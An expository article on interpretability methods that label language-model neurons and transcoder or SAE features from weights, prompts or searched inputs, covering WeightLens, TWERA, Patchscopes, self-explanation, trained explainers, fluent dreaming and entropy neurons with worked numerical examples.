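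A feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B that fires on *all* shows why the inherited tokens help. The tokens whose embeddings best match its encoder vector are *Penh*, *Gaulle* and *Permanente*, but none of them activates it. The feature also has an extremely strong connection with a layer 18 feature whose best matches are *All*, *all* and *ALL*. On the prompt "The team completed all", the layer 18 feature contributed 8.03 to the layer 20 feature, almost as much as the 8.91 directly from the embedding of *all*.

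The check can also discard tokens that belong in the label. For example, a feature in layer 3 fires on Python code that draws graphs with the matplotlib library. It is strongly connected to an earlier feature for *plots* and *plotted*, but neither word activates it without the surrounding code, so WeightLens drops both. The token *receptor* does activate it alone. Texts that strongly activate the feature often contain *receptor* too, so the resulting label is correct, but it gives no hint that the feature is related to graphs.

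The candidates therefore come from the transcoder's weights, but the check is a very simple form of prompt-based labelling. The labels also describe transcoder features rather than the model's own neurons, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that WeightLens can't be applied directly to SAEs.

### How good the labels are

Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored the labels with FADE, a set of automated tests that some of them had helped to develop. It gives four scores:

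- **Clarity:** A language model writes texts that fit the label. The score is close to 1 if these activate the feature much more strongly than ordinary texts do, and 0 if there is no difference.
- **Responsiveness:** A language model rates how closely ordinary texts relate to the label. The score is high if the related texts activate the feature more strongly than a random selection does.
- **Purity:** This uses the same ratings to measure whether unrelated texts also activate the feature.
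- **Faithfulness:** The researchers raise, lower or remove the feature's activation, and a language model judges whether the concept becomes more or less common in the model's output.

Purity is the average precision of the texts when sorted by activation. Suppose the order is related, unrelated, related, unrelated, unrelated. The share of related texts so far is 1/1 at the first related text and 2/3 at the second, so the purity is their average, 0.83. It would be 1 if both related texts came first.

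The table compares WeightLens with MaxAct*, an example-based method, in six of the ten Gemma layers the researchers tested. MaxAct* gave an explainer 15 texts drawn from a feature's 1,000 strongest activations in 2.3 billion tokens.

| Gemma-2-2B layer | Clarity, WeightLens | Clarity, MaxAct* | Responsiveness, WeightLens | Responsiveness, MaxAct* | Purity, WeightLens | Purity, MaxAct* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
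| 0 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 18 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 25 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

WeightLens had higher clarity and lower purity in all ten layers, but its responsiveness was higher only from layer 12 onwards. The results were broadly the same against the labels on Neuronpedia, which also come from example texts.

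The clarity test favors labels that are lists of tokens. A language model given the label *receptor* will write sentences containing *receptor*, and WeightLens has already confirmed that this token activates the feature. Purity is low because such labels omit other text that activates the feature. If a feature also fires on plotting code, for example, texts about plotting will rank high by activation although they are unrelated to the label.

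Adding the promoted tokens lowered clarity by 0.04 to 0.10 in every layer, and having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the result as a sentence recovered only some of the loss. No method scored above 0.15 on faithfulness. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the low faithfulness scores to redundancy, meaning that changing one feature has little effect because other parts of the model can produce the same output.

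WeightLens produced a validated label for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. These percentages include incomplete labels like *receptor*. A feature with no validated token has no label to score, so the comparison with MaxAct* presumably covers the features that suit the method best.

In Gemma and Llama, usable features were most common in the early layers, became scarce in the middle and partly recovered towards the end. Layer 12 of Gemma was the hardest because most of its features fire on very specific patterns of context. Some features in layer 21 were easy again because they link a word to its usual continuation, as in *apologize for*. GPT-2 had no such dip in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that the difference comes from rotary position embeddings (RoPE), a way of encoding word order that Gemma and Llama use and GPT-2 does not.

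Features for which WeightLens found no validated label also had worse example-based labels on Neuronpedia, so collecting texts doesn't give a good label for many of them either.

### Interference

WeightLens needs the single-token check because many strong connections are accidental. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. But a feature in layer 18 has almost 300,000 features in the layers before it. If their directions were random, the largest cosine between any of them and the layer 18 feature would be about 0.09, and a real connection with a cosine of 0.05 would be hard to tell apart from thousands of accidental ones.

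Researchers call these accidental connections interference. Ameisen and colleagues found a lot of interference in their 18-layer model. One feature makes the model say the name of a game, and many of its strongest connections were with features that had no clear relation to games.

Their remedy is to multiply each connection strength by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

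TWERA = (average of a_s × a_t) / (average of a_t) × connection strength

Here a_s is the activation of the earlier feature, a_t is that of the later one, and the averages run over a large sample of text. TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. Neurons A and B from the earlier example, with connection strengths of 3 and 5, show its effect on a sample of four tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Connection strength | TWERA |
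|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later neuron | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | | |
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 21 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

For A, the products of the activations add up to 2 × 4 + 6 × 8 = 56. Dividing by the later neuron's total of 8 gives 7, and multiplying by 3 gives 21. B and the later neuron are never active together, so B's connection drops to zero.

For the game feature, sorting by TWERA kept the sensible connections, such as one with a feature for ultimate frisbee, and moved many unrelated ones down the list. But Ameisen and colleagues also found that many extremely weak connections had high TWERA values, so much of the ranking came from the text sample. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that the results therefore depend on which texts are sampled.

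TWERA also misses inhibition. If an earlier feature reliably prevents a later one from firing, the two are never active together, so TWERA gives this important connection a value of zero. Ameisen and colleagues found such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for well-known people and things suppress a group of "can't answer" features. A description of the "can't answer" features that left out this suppression would omit much of how they work.

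Selecting fewer features reduces interference without changing the connection strengths. Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 addition prompts, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for answers ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. The connection strengths come from the transcoder's weights, but the researchers needed the prompts to decide which connections to look at.

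Better features might have fewer accidental connections. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) avoided this uncertainty in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* by looking at direct connections between tokens. They trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and projected each input token's embedding onto the vocabulary to get the strength of its connection to every possible next token. The strongest connection for the token *IN* was to *utions*, which never follows *IN* in the training text. This connection can only make the model's predictions worse. It exists because 4,096 tokens have to share 256 dimensions.

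Turner, Wu and Batson then measured each connection's effectiveness, an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without the connection, and its helpfulness, which is how much the model's loss would rise without it. The connection from *IN* to *utions* was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective ones from *IN*. Sorting by effectiveness put *T* and *E* at the top instead, which both plausibly follow *IN* in capitalised words.

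Some strong connections were helpful. For example, a feature for Chinese text had its strongest connections with the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But across the model, helpful and harmful connections occurred at every strength, so a reader can't tell them apart by strength alone.

Estimating effectiveness took about 537 million tokens of text, more than five times as many as the model had seen in training. The estimates let the team remove the least effective 70% of connections while raising the model's loss, which was about 3.3, by only 0.01. But writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs turns the model's 2.9 million parameters into 331 million connections, and in a random sample, 47.6% of them were helpful on average. Removing interference perfectly would still leave tens of millions of connections to explain in a model with one layer.

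### Why attention makes the input depend on context

The connection strengths above cover only what travels along the residual stream at a single position, not what attention brings in from other positions. If s is an earlier position and x_s is the residual stream there, before the attention layer, one head adds the following to a feature's input:

contribution of s = attention to s × (encoder vector · M x_s)

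M is a fixed matrix that the head applies to everything it moves. In the first layer, x_s depends only on the token at s and its position, so the weights are enough to calculate the part in brackets for any token. The attention to s is a share between 0 and 1. The head calculates a score for each position, exponentiates it, and divides by the sum of the exponentiated scores, so each share depends on every other token in the text so far.

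Suppose the part in brackets is 6 for *horse* and −2 for *Monday*. If the head gives *horse* 0.9 of its attention and *Monday* 0.1, the contribution is 5.4 − 0.2 = 5.2. If those shares are reversed, it is 0.6 − 1.8 = −1.2. The tokens and the weights are the same in both cases, but a feature with no other input would fire only in the first.

Turner, Wu and Batson describe a feature whose direct connections make little sense without attention. It fires on line breaks in blocks of repeated declarations in program code. Its strongest positive connections are with positions in the text, and its connection with the line-break token is weak. Attention also brings in information about position, which almost exactly cancels the direct connections with position. Someone who saw only the direct connections would probably conclude, wrongly, that the feature tracks position. Attention to tokens such as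 *public* provides evidence that the text is code, both at line breaks and at other kinds of blank space. Strong negative connections with the other blank tokens keep the feature from firing on them.

Even with a text available, tracing a feature's inputs usually doesn't explain why the model attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention shares fixed at their values on a particular prompt. One of their prompts mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". Their analysis correctly traces the prediction *Sally* to the earlier *Sally*, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it also followed *Aunt*.

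To account for context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a second method, CircuitLens, which does rely on example texts. It samples 100 activations from across a feature's whole range and calculates which earlier tokens contributed to each one, and through which attention heads. It then hides all tokens except those that contributed strongly and the one where the feature fired. It groups the texts by which features and heads contributed, and an explainer describes each group before combining the descriptions. One feature in layer 12 seemed to fire on unrelated nouns. Hiding the tokens that contributed little showed that most of these nouns referred back to something already mentioned, and they often followed *the*, *this* or *former*.

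CircuitLens labels had higher clarity than MaxAct* labels in all ten layers when both methods used the same 2.3 billion tokens. The researchers also ran CircuitLens on only 24 million tokens, about a hundredth of the text MaxAct* used, and added the tokens from WeightLens to the labels. These labels had higher clarity than the MaxAct* labels in eight of the ten layers, but lower purity and responsiveness in nine. Information from the weights can therefore make up for some missing text, but the labels still miss much of what activates the features.

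### Context from a single text

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) presents a way to recover some context from the weights with almost no text. The method labels the model's own neurons without a transcoder, but it works only in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model.

It depends on attention heads that spread their attention widely and fairly evenly across tokens. Suppose a head attends to 500 earlier tokens whose exponentiated scores all lie between 0.8 and 1.2, with an average of 1. These add up to about 500 in almost any text, so a token with an exponentiated score of 1.2 receives about 0.24% of the attention. If a single token could have one of 500, it would double the total and halve every other token's share. A head with a stable total therefore comes close to adding up separate contributions from each token, unaffected by the rest of the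 text.

Gibson found six such heads in the first layer. Their combined effect on a neuron's input is approximately

input from context ≈ p₁c(token 1) + p₂c(token 2) + …

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the heads' preferences for each position, and c is the contribution of a token to this neuron. To calculate c, one needs how much each head favours the token, what the token adds to the neuron's input once the head has moved it, and the head's total. The weights supply the first two. Gibson took the totals from one ordinary piece of writing, the calibration text, and used them for all other texts.

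Each neuron now has a list of contributions from the whole vocabulary, like a token list but for words anywhere in the preceding text. For neuron 704, the top of the list includes *favour*, *colour*, *Labour* and *BBC*, and the bottom includes *color*, *center*, *Texas* and *gotten*. The neuron responds to Commonwealth English rather than American English. It did not activate on the calibration text, so an example-based method with only that text could not have found this.

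Gibson kept neurons for which at least 20 tokens had large contributions, which left more than a hundred. DeepSeek-R1 labelled each one from its top 50 tokens, with topics such as astronomy, elections and role-playing games. Most of the lists had a recognisable topic, but Gibson told DeepSeek-R1 to leave out neurons with offensive associations or many meaningless tokens, so the published labels look tidier than the full set.

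On 1,000 random web texts, the approximate input from the six heads had a median correlation of 0.95 with their true input and left about 14% of the variance unexplained. This test doesn't score the labels or cover the neuron's other inputs. Gibson also calculated the lists only for when the current token is *the*, halfway through the longest text the model can process. A neuron could respond to the same context differently at another word.

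The approximation is worse for texts with an unusual share of common words like *the* and *of*. Gibson's formula consistently underestimated how strongly a neuron for religious texts responded to the Bible, and the heads' totals were also atypical for program code. A calibration text of the same kind would help, but then the researcher has to know in advance what kind of text the neuron responds to.

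Extending the method to later layers is harder because the vectors that attention moves there already depend on context, so a token no longer has one fixed contribution. Many current models, including Llama and Gemma, pose a further problem even in the first layer because they use RoPE. With RoPE, a head may attend more to one token than another at some positions and less at others. Gibson's early experiments on Pythia models, which also use RoPE, did not rule out that this happens in practice.

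## Methods that need no text collection but still run the model

Gibson's calculation needs one ordinary text. Other methods can explain a new vector without any collected text, but they still run a language model, either on a short fixed prompt or on an input that a search program builds.

### Inserting a vector into a prompt

A language model constantly turns vectors in its residual stream into words. One way to describe a vector is therefore to place it in the stream and see what the model writes. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, developed a general version of this idea:

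1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", and copy the residual stream at one position and layer.
2. Write a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as *x*.
3. Run the model on the second prompt, replacing the stream at the placeholder with the copied vector at a chosen layer.
4. Let the model continue the text.

The second prompt determines what kind of answer the model gives. One template shows several tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, and ends with the placeholder, so the model tends to write the token that the vector resembles. Another lists three names, each with a short description, and ends with the placeholder, so the model tends to write a description.

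With the second template, the chat model Vicuna-13B generated different descriptions of the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" depending on the layer the vector came from. It described a country in the United Kingdom for layers 1 and 2, the title of the Prince of Wales's wife for layer 5, and Diana herself for layer 6. The early layers had apparently not yet combined *Wales* with the words before it.

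Vocabulary projection is a special case of this procedure that inserts the vector at the last layer, leaving only the unembedding matrix to apply. If the vector is inserted earlier, the remaining layers process it first. From layer 10 onwards, the copying template recovered the model's next-token prediction better than direct projection did in all four models that Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested. In the first ten layers, the two methods performed about the same.

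These experiments needed a source prompt because they used activations. With a weight vector, the only text is the template, though this still counts as prompt-based labelling.

The layers after the insertion can also add information. Vicuna's description for layer 6 mentions Diana's humanitarian work, but the vector may have identified only Diana, and later layers may have supplied the rest. As Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge, the method shows what the model can work out from a vector, which may be more than the vector contains.

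The placeholder can also interfere. When the researchers inserted each vector at the layer it came from, the descriptions became more like Wikipedia's up to about layer 5, then gradually less like them. They suspect the placeholder causes this decline. If the vector goes in at layer 8, the earlier layers have already processed the letter *x*, and every token the model writes can attend to those layers' representations of it. Inserting the vector near the start of the model avoids most of this interference.

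### Self-explanation and the choice of scale

In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) applied the technique to SAE features. Their template contains a request for the meaning of the word "X" and the start of an answer, "The meaning of the word 'X' is". At layer 2, they replaced the residual stream at each *X* with the feature's decoder vector, multiplied by a number they call the scale.

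The results depend heavily on the scale. The first layer after the insertion normalises its input, so its output hardly depends on the scale, but the model then adds that output to the unnormalised vector. Suppose the decoder vector has length 1 and the next few layers add a vector of length 20. At a scale of 5, the added vector is four times as long as the inserted one and can outweigh it. At a scale of 200, the added vector is a tenth as long and barely changes the inserted one.

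In practice, the model gave contradictory explanations at low scales and empty ones at high scales, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words". The best scale differed between features, so the researchers generated explanations at 32 scales from 0 to 200 and ranked them:

rank score = α × self-similarity − (1 − α) × entropy

Self-similarity is the cosine between the decoder vector and the stream at the last token of the prompt, measured in layer 16. It indicates whether information about the feature has reached the position where the answer starts. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the first token of its answer. The formula needs both, because self-similarity keeps rising after the explanations have become generic, while entropy is usually lowest at scales that are too small. (The researchers first bring the two measures to a similar range, and α sets their relative weight.)

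Kharlapenko and colleagues tested the method on half of the SAE features for layer 6 of Gemma 2B, the predecessor of Gemma-2-2B, after removing features with low self-similarity. Llama 70B judged that the explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's example-based labels in 51% to 54% of cases. The researchers then checked 100 of the disagreements by hand. They counted them twice, because the method often gives the meaning of a word when the feature responds to the word itself:

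| Result | Lenient count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 30 | 29 |
| Only the self-explanation correct | 33 | 20 |
| Only the Neuronpedia label correct | 9 | 21 |
| Both correct, but the right self-explanation ranked below third | 5 | 10 |
| Neither correct | 15 | 15 |
| Feature hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

For someone who reads only the three top-ranked explanations, self-explanation was right for 63 features on the lenient count, compared with 44 for Neuronpedia. On the strict count, self-explanation was right for 49 and Neuronpedia for 60. Neuronpedia's labels were also a weak baseline, because GPT-3.5 wrote them from only a few top examples.

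The difference between the two counts reflects a typical failure. One feature fires on words that begin with *Char*, but the model explained it as a gift (presumably from *charity*) or as something pleasant or charming, and these answers don't reveal the pattern. A second template, which tells the model to repeat "X" four times, recovers such tokens fairly well, so Kharlapenko and colleagues recommend using both templates.

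The template's wording can also influence the explanation. Nguyen, a reader who tried the method, replaced *word* in the template with *concept* or *number* and got somewhat different explanations at higher scales. Shortening the template to little more than the placeholder was meant to reduce this influence.

Failures are hard to detect automatically. A feature for *Sara* and *trace* had high self-similarity, but neither template explained it correctly. Another feature, for phrases that go from "the first" to "the second", had low self-similarity although both templates captured some of its meaning.

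### Training an explainer to read vectors

An ordinary model has never learned to describe vectors that someone inserts into its stream. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to do this. Their explainer receives a question about what activates a direction, the number of the layer, and the vector itself, which takes the place of a token at the embedding layer. Training makes the known description of that vector more probable:

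loss = average of −log P(description | vector, layer)

The model under study was Llama-3.1-8B, and the vectors were SAE features from its residual stream. The researchers took the descriptions from Neuronpedia and tested the explainers on 1,550 features that they had left out of training. GPT-4.1-mini rated how closely each new description matched Neuronpedia's. A simulator also predicted activations from the description, as in OpenAI's pipeline. Both scores are multiplied by 100:

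| Source of the description | Match with Neuronpedia | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained | 74.1 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five scales | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| Neuronpedia's own labels | 100 | 43.3 |

The fourth row is a baseline that copies the label of the training feature with the largest dot product, without generating an explanation. Its score of 58.5 means that many test features had close relatives in the training set, so an explainer could do fairly well by remembering those features and their labels. The trained models scored clearly higher.

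Using the same model as subject and explainer also helped, especially on vectors unlike those in training. On whole residual stream activations, trained Llama-3.1-8B had a simulation score of 49.7 and Qwen3-8B only 21.1. Li and colleagues attribute this to how similar the explainer's internal vectors are to the subject's. Llama-3.1-70B explained the smaller model much better when they first trained a matrix to translate that model's vectors into its own.

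When Gemma-2-9B was the subject, the best explainer was its instruction-tuned version, which scored 57 for matching Neuronpedia's labels. Copying scored 33 and the untrained model scored 24. The ranking of the methods was similar, but the descriptions were considerably worse.

Explaining a new vector this way takes no example texts, but the explainer's training labels came from example texts, and the SAEs were also trained on text. The method still greatly reduces the work in practice, because the explainer can learn much of the task from a small labelled set. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the full training set, the Llama explainer reached 71% of its final score for matching Neuronpedia and 80% of its final simulation score.

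The explainer's descriptions had a slightly higher simulation score than the Neuronpedia labels it was trained on, presumably because individual labels are wrong in different ways while the correct patterns recur. For example, Neuronpedia describes one feature as technical terms for computational processes, although it fires on phrases like *rather than*. The explainer described it as phrases that indicate a contrast.

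Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge gave the lowest rating. They attributed about 44% of these failures to Neuronpedia's labels, 11% to the judge, 18% to features that fire too rarely to characterise, and only about 27% to other mistakes by the explainer.

Training can average out random errors in the labels, but not errors that most of the labels share. Gaps in the text collection, such as too few refusals, can therefore carry over to the explainer.

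### Would this work for neurons?

The scores above are for SAE features and residual stream activations. There is little direct evidence that the same methods would label a neuron from its weights.

Avrahamy and colleagues inserted neurons' output weights into a copying template when they tested ROTATE's channels with Patchscopes. The test suggests that a model can produce recognisable words from these weights, but the researchers didn't score any descriptions written this way, so it doesn't show how good the labels would be.

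Inserting a neuron's output weights should produce a description of the neuron's effect, such as "war" for the unit that fires on texts about bidding. An SAE feature's decoder vector represents roughly what the feature detects, because an SAE reconstructs the same vector it reads, but a neuron's output weights can point in a completely different direction from its input weights. To learn what activates a gated neuron, one would have to insert its gate and in vectors, and none of these studies reports descriptions made from them.

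The closest evidence comes from early experiments in which Li and colleagues tried vectors from parts of the model outside the residual stream and found that explainers struggled to learn the descriptions. They suspect that a vector has to be inserted into the same type of location it came from. They give no scores and don't specify which parts they tried, so the finding may not apply to a neuron's weights, which have the same length as stream vectors and interact with the stream directly.

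If a polysemantic neuron's vector combines *ride*, *platform* and many weaker directions, the model might describe only the strongest direction or produce a vague mixture. Inserting ROTATE's channels one at a time might help, and inserting the vector with its sign reversed might cover negative activations, but none of these studies scored labels from either approach.

Results for other labelling methods suggest that scores may not carry over between SAE features and neurons. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested example-based labels on both. Sentences written to fit the label activated the unit more strongly than unrelated sentences for 30% of residual stream SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B, but for 86% of neurons in the model's instruction-tuned version. A judge recognised the unit's effect on generated text for 72% of the features but only 37% of the neurons, where guessing would give 33%. The researchers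 left methods that insert vectors for future work.

### Searching for an artificial input

Researchers have also tested programs that search for an input that activates a neuron as strongly as possible, instead of looking through a collection of texts. This technique, often called dreaming, is standard for image models, where a program can increase the activation by changing pixels slightly. It is harder with text because a program can't change a token slightly and can only replace it with another.

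Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, search over whole tokens and penalise gibberish:

score = activation − λ × average of −log P(token | preceding tokens)

The average is the prompt's cross-entropy, which is low for text that a language model finds predictable. The number λ determines how much fluency counts. Two prompts that the search found for neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B show its effect:

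| End of the prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a specific frequency, so for example* | 7.34 | 3.48 | 6.99 | 3.86 |
| *Thedate\*KKril%). example,* | 10.16 | 8.16 | 9.34 | 2.00 |

With λ = 0.1 the garbled prompt wins, and with λ = 1 the readable one does. For comparison, 12-token excerpts from the Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1, so the readable prompt is as predictable as ordinary text. Nobody knows the best λ for a neuron in advance. The search therefore uses eight values between 0.1 and 10 and keeps the best prompt for each:

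1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens.
2. Use the gradient of the score to estimate, for each position, how much every token in the vocabulary would improve the prompt, and keep the 512 most promising tokens.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token with one of these candidates.
4. Run the model on all 256 variants and keep the best one for each value of λ.

Step 4 is necessary because a gradient describes tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large change. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one prompt, which helps it escape dead ends. In total it runs the model on about 77,000 prompts, which takes around 200 seconds on one GPU.

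Neuron 5 responds to phrases that introduce examples, including *for example*, *i.e.* and the Spanish *ejemplo*. The search also found misspellings such as *exmaple*, and combinations such as *ie for example*. People would hardly ever write such combinations, but they suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases. Thompson and colleagues compared the prompts with the neuron's 64 strongest activations in 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, the prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher.

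Like top examples from a collection, these inputs show only what activates a neuron most strongly. Prompts that pushed neuron 5's activation above 5 almost always involved example phrases, but many other kinds of prompt produced activations up to 5. The search can also miss a neuron's main trigger. Across 60 runs from different starting points, the highest activation for neuron 5 varied from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run that reaches only a low activation is weak evidence about a neuron.

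An input that strongly activates a neuron isn't always informative. For neuron 1000 in layer 3, the search found prompts that activated the neuron more strongly than any text in the collection. The prompts contained words like *modules* and *subsystem*, numbered list items, and *depending*, and the researchers couldn't work out what the neuron does. They didn't use the prompts to write and score labels for any neuron, so there is no measure of how well an explainer would do with them.

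Without a limit on cross-entropy, a search for inputs that align the residual stream with random directions found stronger inputs than a scan of 100 million tokens from the Pile. With cross-entropy below 6, the scan did slightly better, so the search's advantage came mainly from unusual text. Because the search can find strong inputs even for random directions, finding one for a neuron is no evidence that the neuron represents a concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues' experiments with BERT led to a similar conclusion.

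Computing time limits how many neurons researchers can examine this way. A scan of a text collection can record every neuron at once, but the search must be run separately for each one. Pythia-12B has 20,480 neurons per layer, so searching once for each neuron in a single layer would take more than 1,100 GPU-hours.

Constructing inputs from token lists takes less computation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 "dead" Gemma-2-2B SAE features, which had never fired on the texts Neuronpedia used. They collected tokens for each feature from vocabulary projection and from amplifying the feature on random prompts. They then built 1,450 short token sequences from these lists, and Gemini wrote another 150 sentences from the feature's descriptions. At least one input activated 62% of the dead residual stream features but only 9% of the dead MLP features. In 73% of the successful cases, a single token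 after the opening marker was enough. Vocabulary projection can therefore suggest inputs that a large text collection missed, but the researchers did not run this test on neurons.

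## What the weights leave undetermined

A neuron's weights fully specify its response to any residual stream vector, but people usually want a label to describe other things, such as which texts activate the neuron and how it affects the model's predictions. Even a perfect method for reading one neuron's weights would sometimes fail to reveal these things.

### Neurons that no token list describes

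Gurnee and colleagues found neurons with large output weights that act mainly through the final normalisation. They named them entropy neurons, because changing their activations changes the entropy of the model's prediction, or how uncertain it is. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explained how these neurons work.

GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. Stolfo and colleagues used the unembedding matrix to divide this space into 768 perpendicular directions, sorted by how strongly each affects the token scores. About the last dozen have close to zero effect. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions. Their output increases the length of the residual stream vector, so the final normalisation divides it by a larger number and all the scores move closer together.

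Suppose the stream is (5, 1, 1). After normalisation, the first entry is the score of *mule*, the second is the score of *horse*, and the third affects neither. RMSNorm divides by 3, so the scores are 1.67 and 0.33, and *mule* gets 79% of the probability. A neuron with output weights (0, 0, 1) has a vocabulary projection of zero for both tokens, but an activation of 6 changes the stream to (5, 1, 7). The divisor rises to 5, the scores fall to 1 and 0.2, and the probability of *mule* falls to 69%.

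The same neuron could also make the model more confident. If the stream had been (5, 1, −7), an activation of 6 would have changed it to (5, 1, −1) and raised *mule* from 69% to 79%. The neuron's own weights don't determine which effect it has.

Stolfo and colleagues measured this effect in real models by setting a neuron's activation to its average and recording how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the test with the divisor fixed at its original value. For the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, about 80% of the effect came from the change in the divisor. In Pythia and Gemma 2B the share was only 30% to 40%, so the explanation is less complete for those models.

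One of these neurons, number 2378 in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, is most active when the model repeats an earlier passage. When the researchers capped its activation during repeated text, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. They describe the neuron as a hedge that slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents a very large loss when it is confidently wrong.

Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. These neurons have a token list, but the tokens on it share no meaning. To recognise the pattern, the researchers needed token counts from the training text. For GPT-2, whose training text is not public, they used a similar collection of text.

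Neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia-410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This moves the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, because the model tends to predict common tokens more often than their frequency justifies. Someone who recognised the pattern in the weights but didn't know about this tendency could conclude that the neuron moves predictions away from those frequencies.

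Other neurons respond to a token's position rather than its identity. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found a few that fired only at the first few positions of a text. They found these while counting neurons that never fire in OPT, an older family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On more than 20 million tokens from varied sources, over 70% of the neurons in some layers of the largest model never fired. All the layers with many such neurons were in the first half of the network.

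Voita and colleagues then searched for neurons whose firing depends on position in Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and program code alike. Some fire throughout certain ranges of positions and nowhere else, regardless of the text's content. Their output weights don't seem to favour any meaningful set of tokens, so projecting those weights onto the vocabulary doesn't reveal what the neurons do.

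Statistics on the weights can identify some of these neurons. For entropy neurons, Stolfo and colleagues calculate

ρ = length of the part of the output weights in the lowest k directions / length of the output weights

With k = 12 in GPT-2 Small, a random vector would have a ρ of about 0.125. The neurons with the highest ρ also had the largest effects through the normalisation. Gurnee and colleagues similarly used weight patterns to find neurons that make an attention head attend to the first token, which practically switches the head off.

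For positional neurons, one could list positions instead of tokens by taking the dot product of the input weights with the vector that OPT or GPT-2 learns for each position. But many current models have no such vectors, and Voita and colleagues found that a small model they trained without any position encoding still developed positional neurons.

These statistics assign a neuron to a type, but researchers had to run models on text to learn what that type does. The statistics also don't show when the neuron is active. A high ρ could suggest the label "changes the model's confidence", but it wouldn't show that neuron 2378 is active on repeated passages.

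### Effects that later layers change

Vocabulary projection estimates a neuron's direct effect on the token scores. Unless the neuron is in the last layer, later layers also process its output, and these indirect effects can cancel or reverse the direct one.

For example, suppose a neuron raises the score of *mule* by 2 and also adds 1 to the sum of a plain neuron in the next layer. That later neuron lowers the score of *mule* by 3 per unit of activation. The total effect depends on the later neuron's sum before the addition, which varies with the text. If the sum was 0.5, the later neuron's activation rises to 1.5 and the total effect on *mule* is 2 − 3 = −1. If the sum was −5, the activation stays at zero and the total effect is +2.

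*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a case in a four-layer model where later layers erase much of what a first-layer attention head writes. Projecting a component's output onto the vocabulary can then be misleading because it ignores this erasure.

The same problem occurs in Chinchilla, a larger model from DeepMind. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) compares the direct and total effects of its components as it answers multiple-choice questions. For the 45 components with the largest direct effects on the correct answer, the total effect followed the direct effect "only somewhat". The top two had much smaller total effects than direct ones. One attention head in layer 24 had a large total effect, mostly through later heads.

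Indirect effects also make it harder to determine what activates a neuron. In GPT-2 Small, certain attention heads detect repeated text, and their direct contribution to entropy neurons is often negative. Yet when Stolfo and colleagues disabled the most important of these heads, the average activation of neuron 2378 during repetition fell from about 9 to about 4. Components in between presumably reverse the signal, so the connection strength between the head and the neuron would have the opposite sign to the head's overall effect.

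Sometimes a token list describes a change that matters mainly inside the network. The largest OPT model has 5,351 neurons that fire almost exclusively on one to five tokens, usually forms of the same word. Voita and colleagues found that more than 80% of these neurons suppress the tokens that trigger them. One in layer 5 fires on *weather*, promotes *patterns* and *conditions*, and suppresses *weather*. The researchers think this suppression removes the current word from the residual stream while the model prepares to predict the next one. Here the bottom of the output list is more informative about what activates the neuron than about what the model will write.

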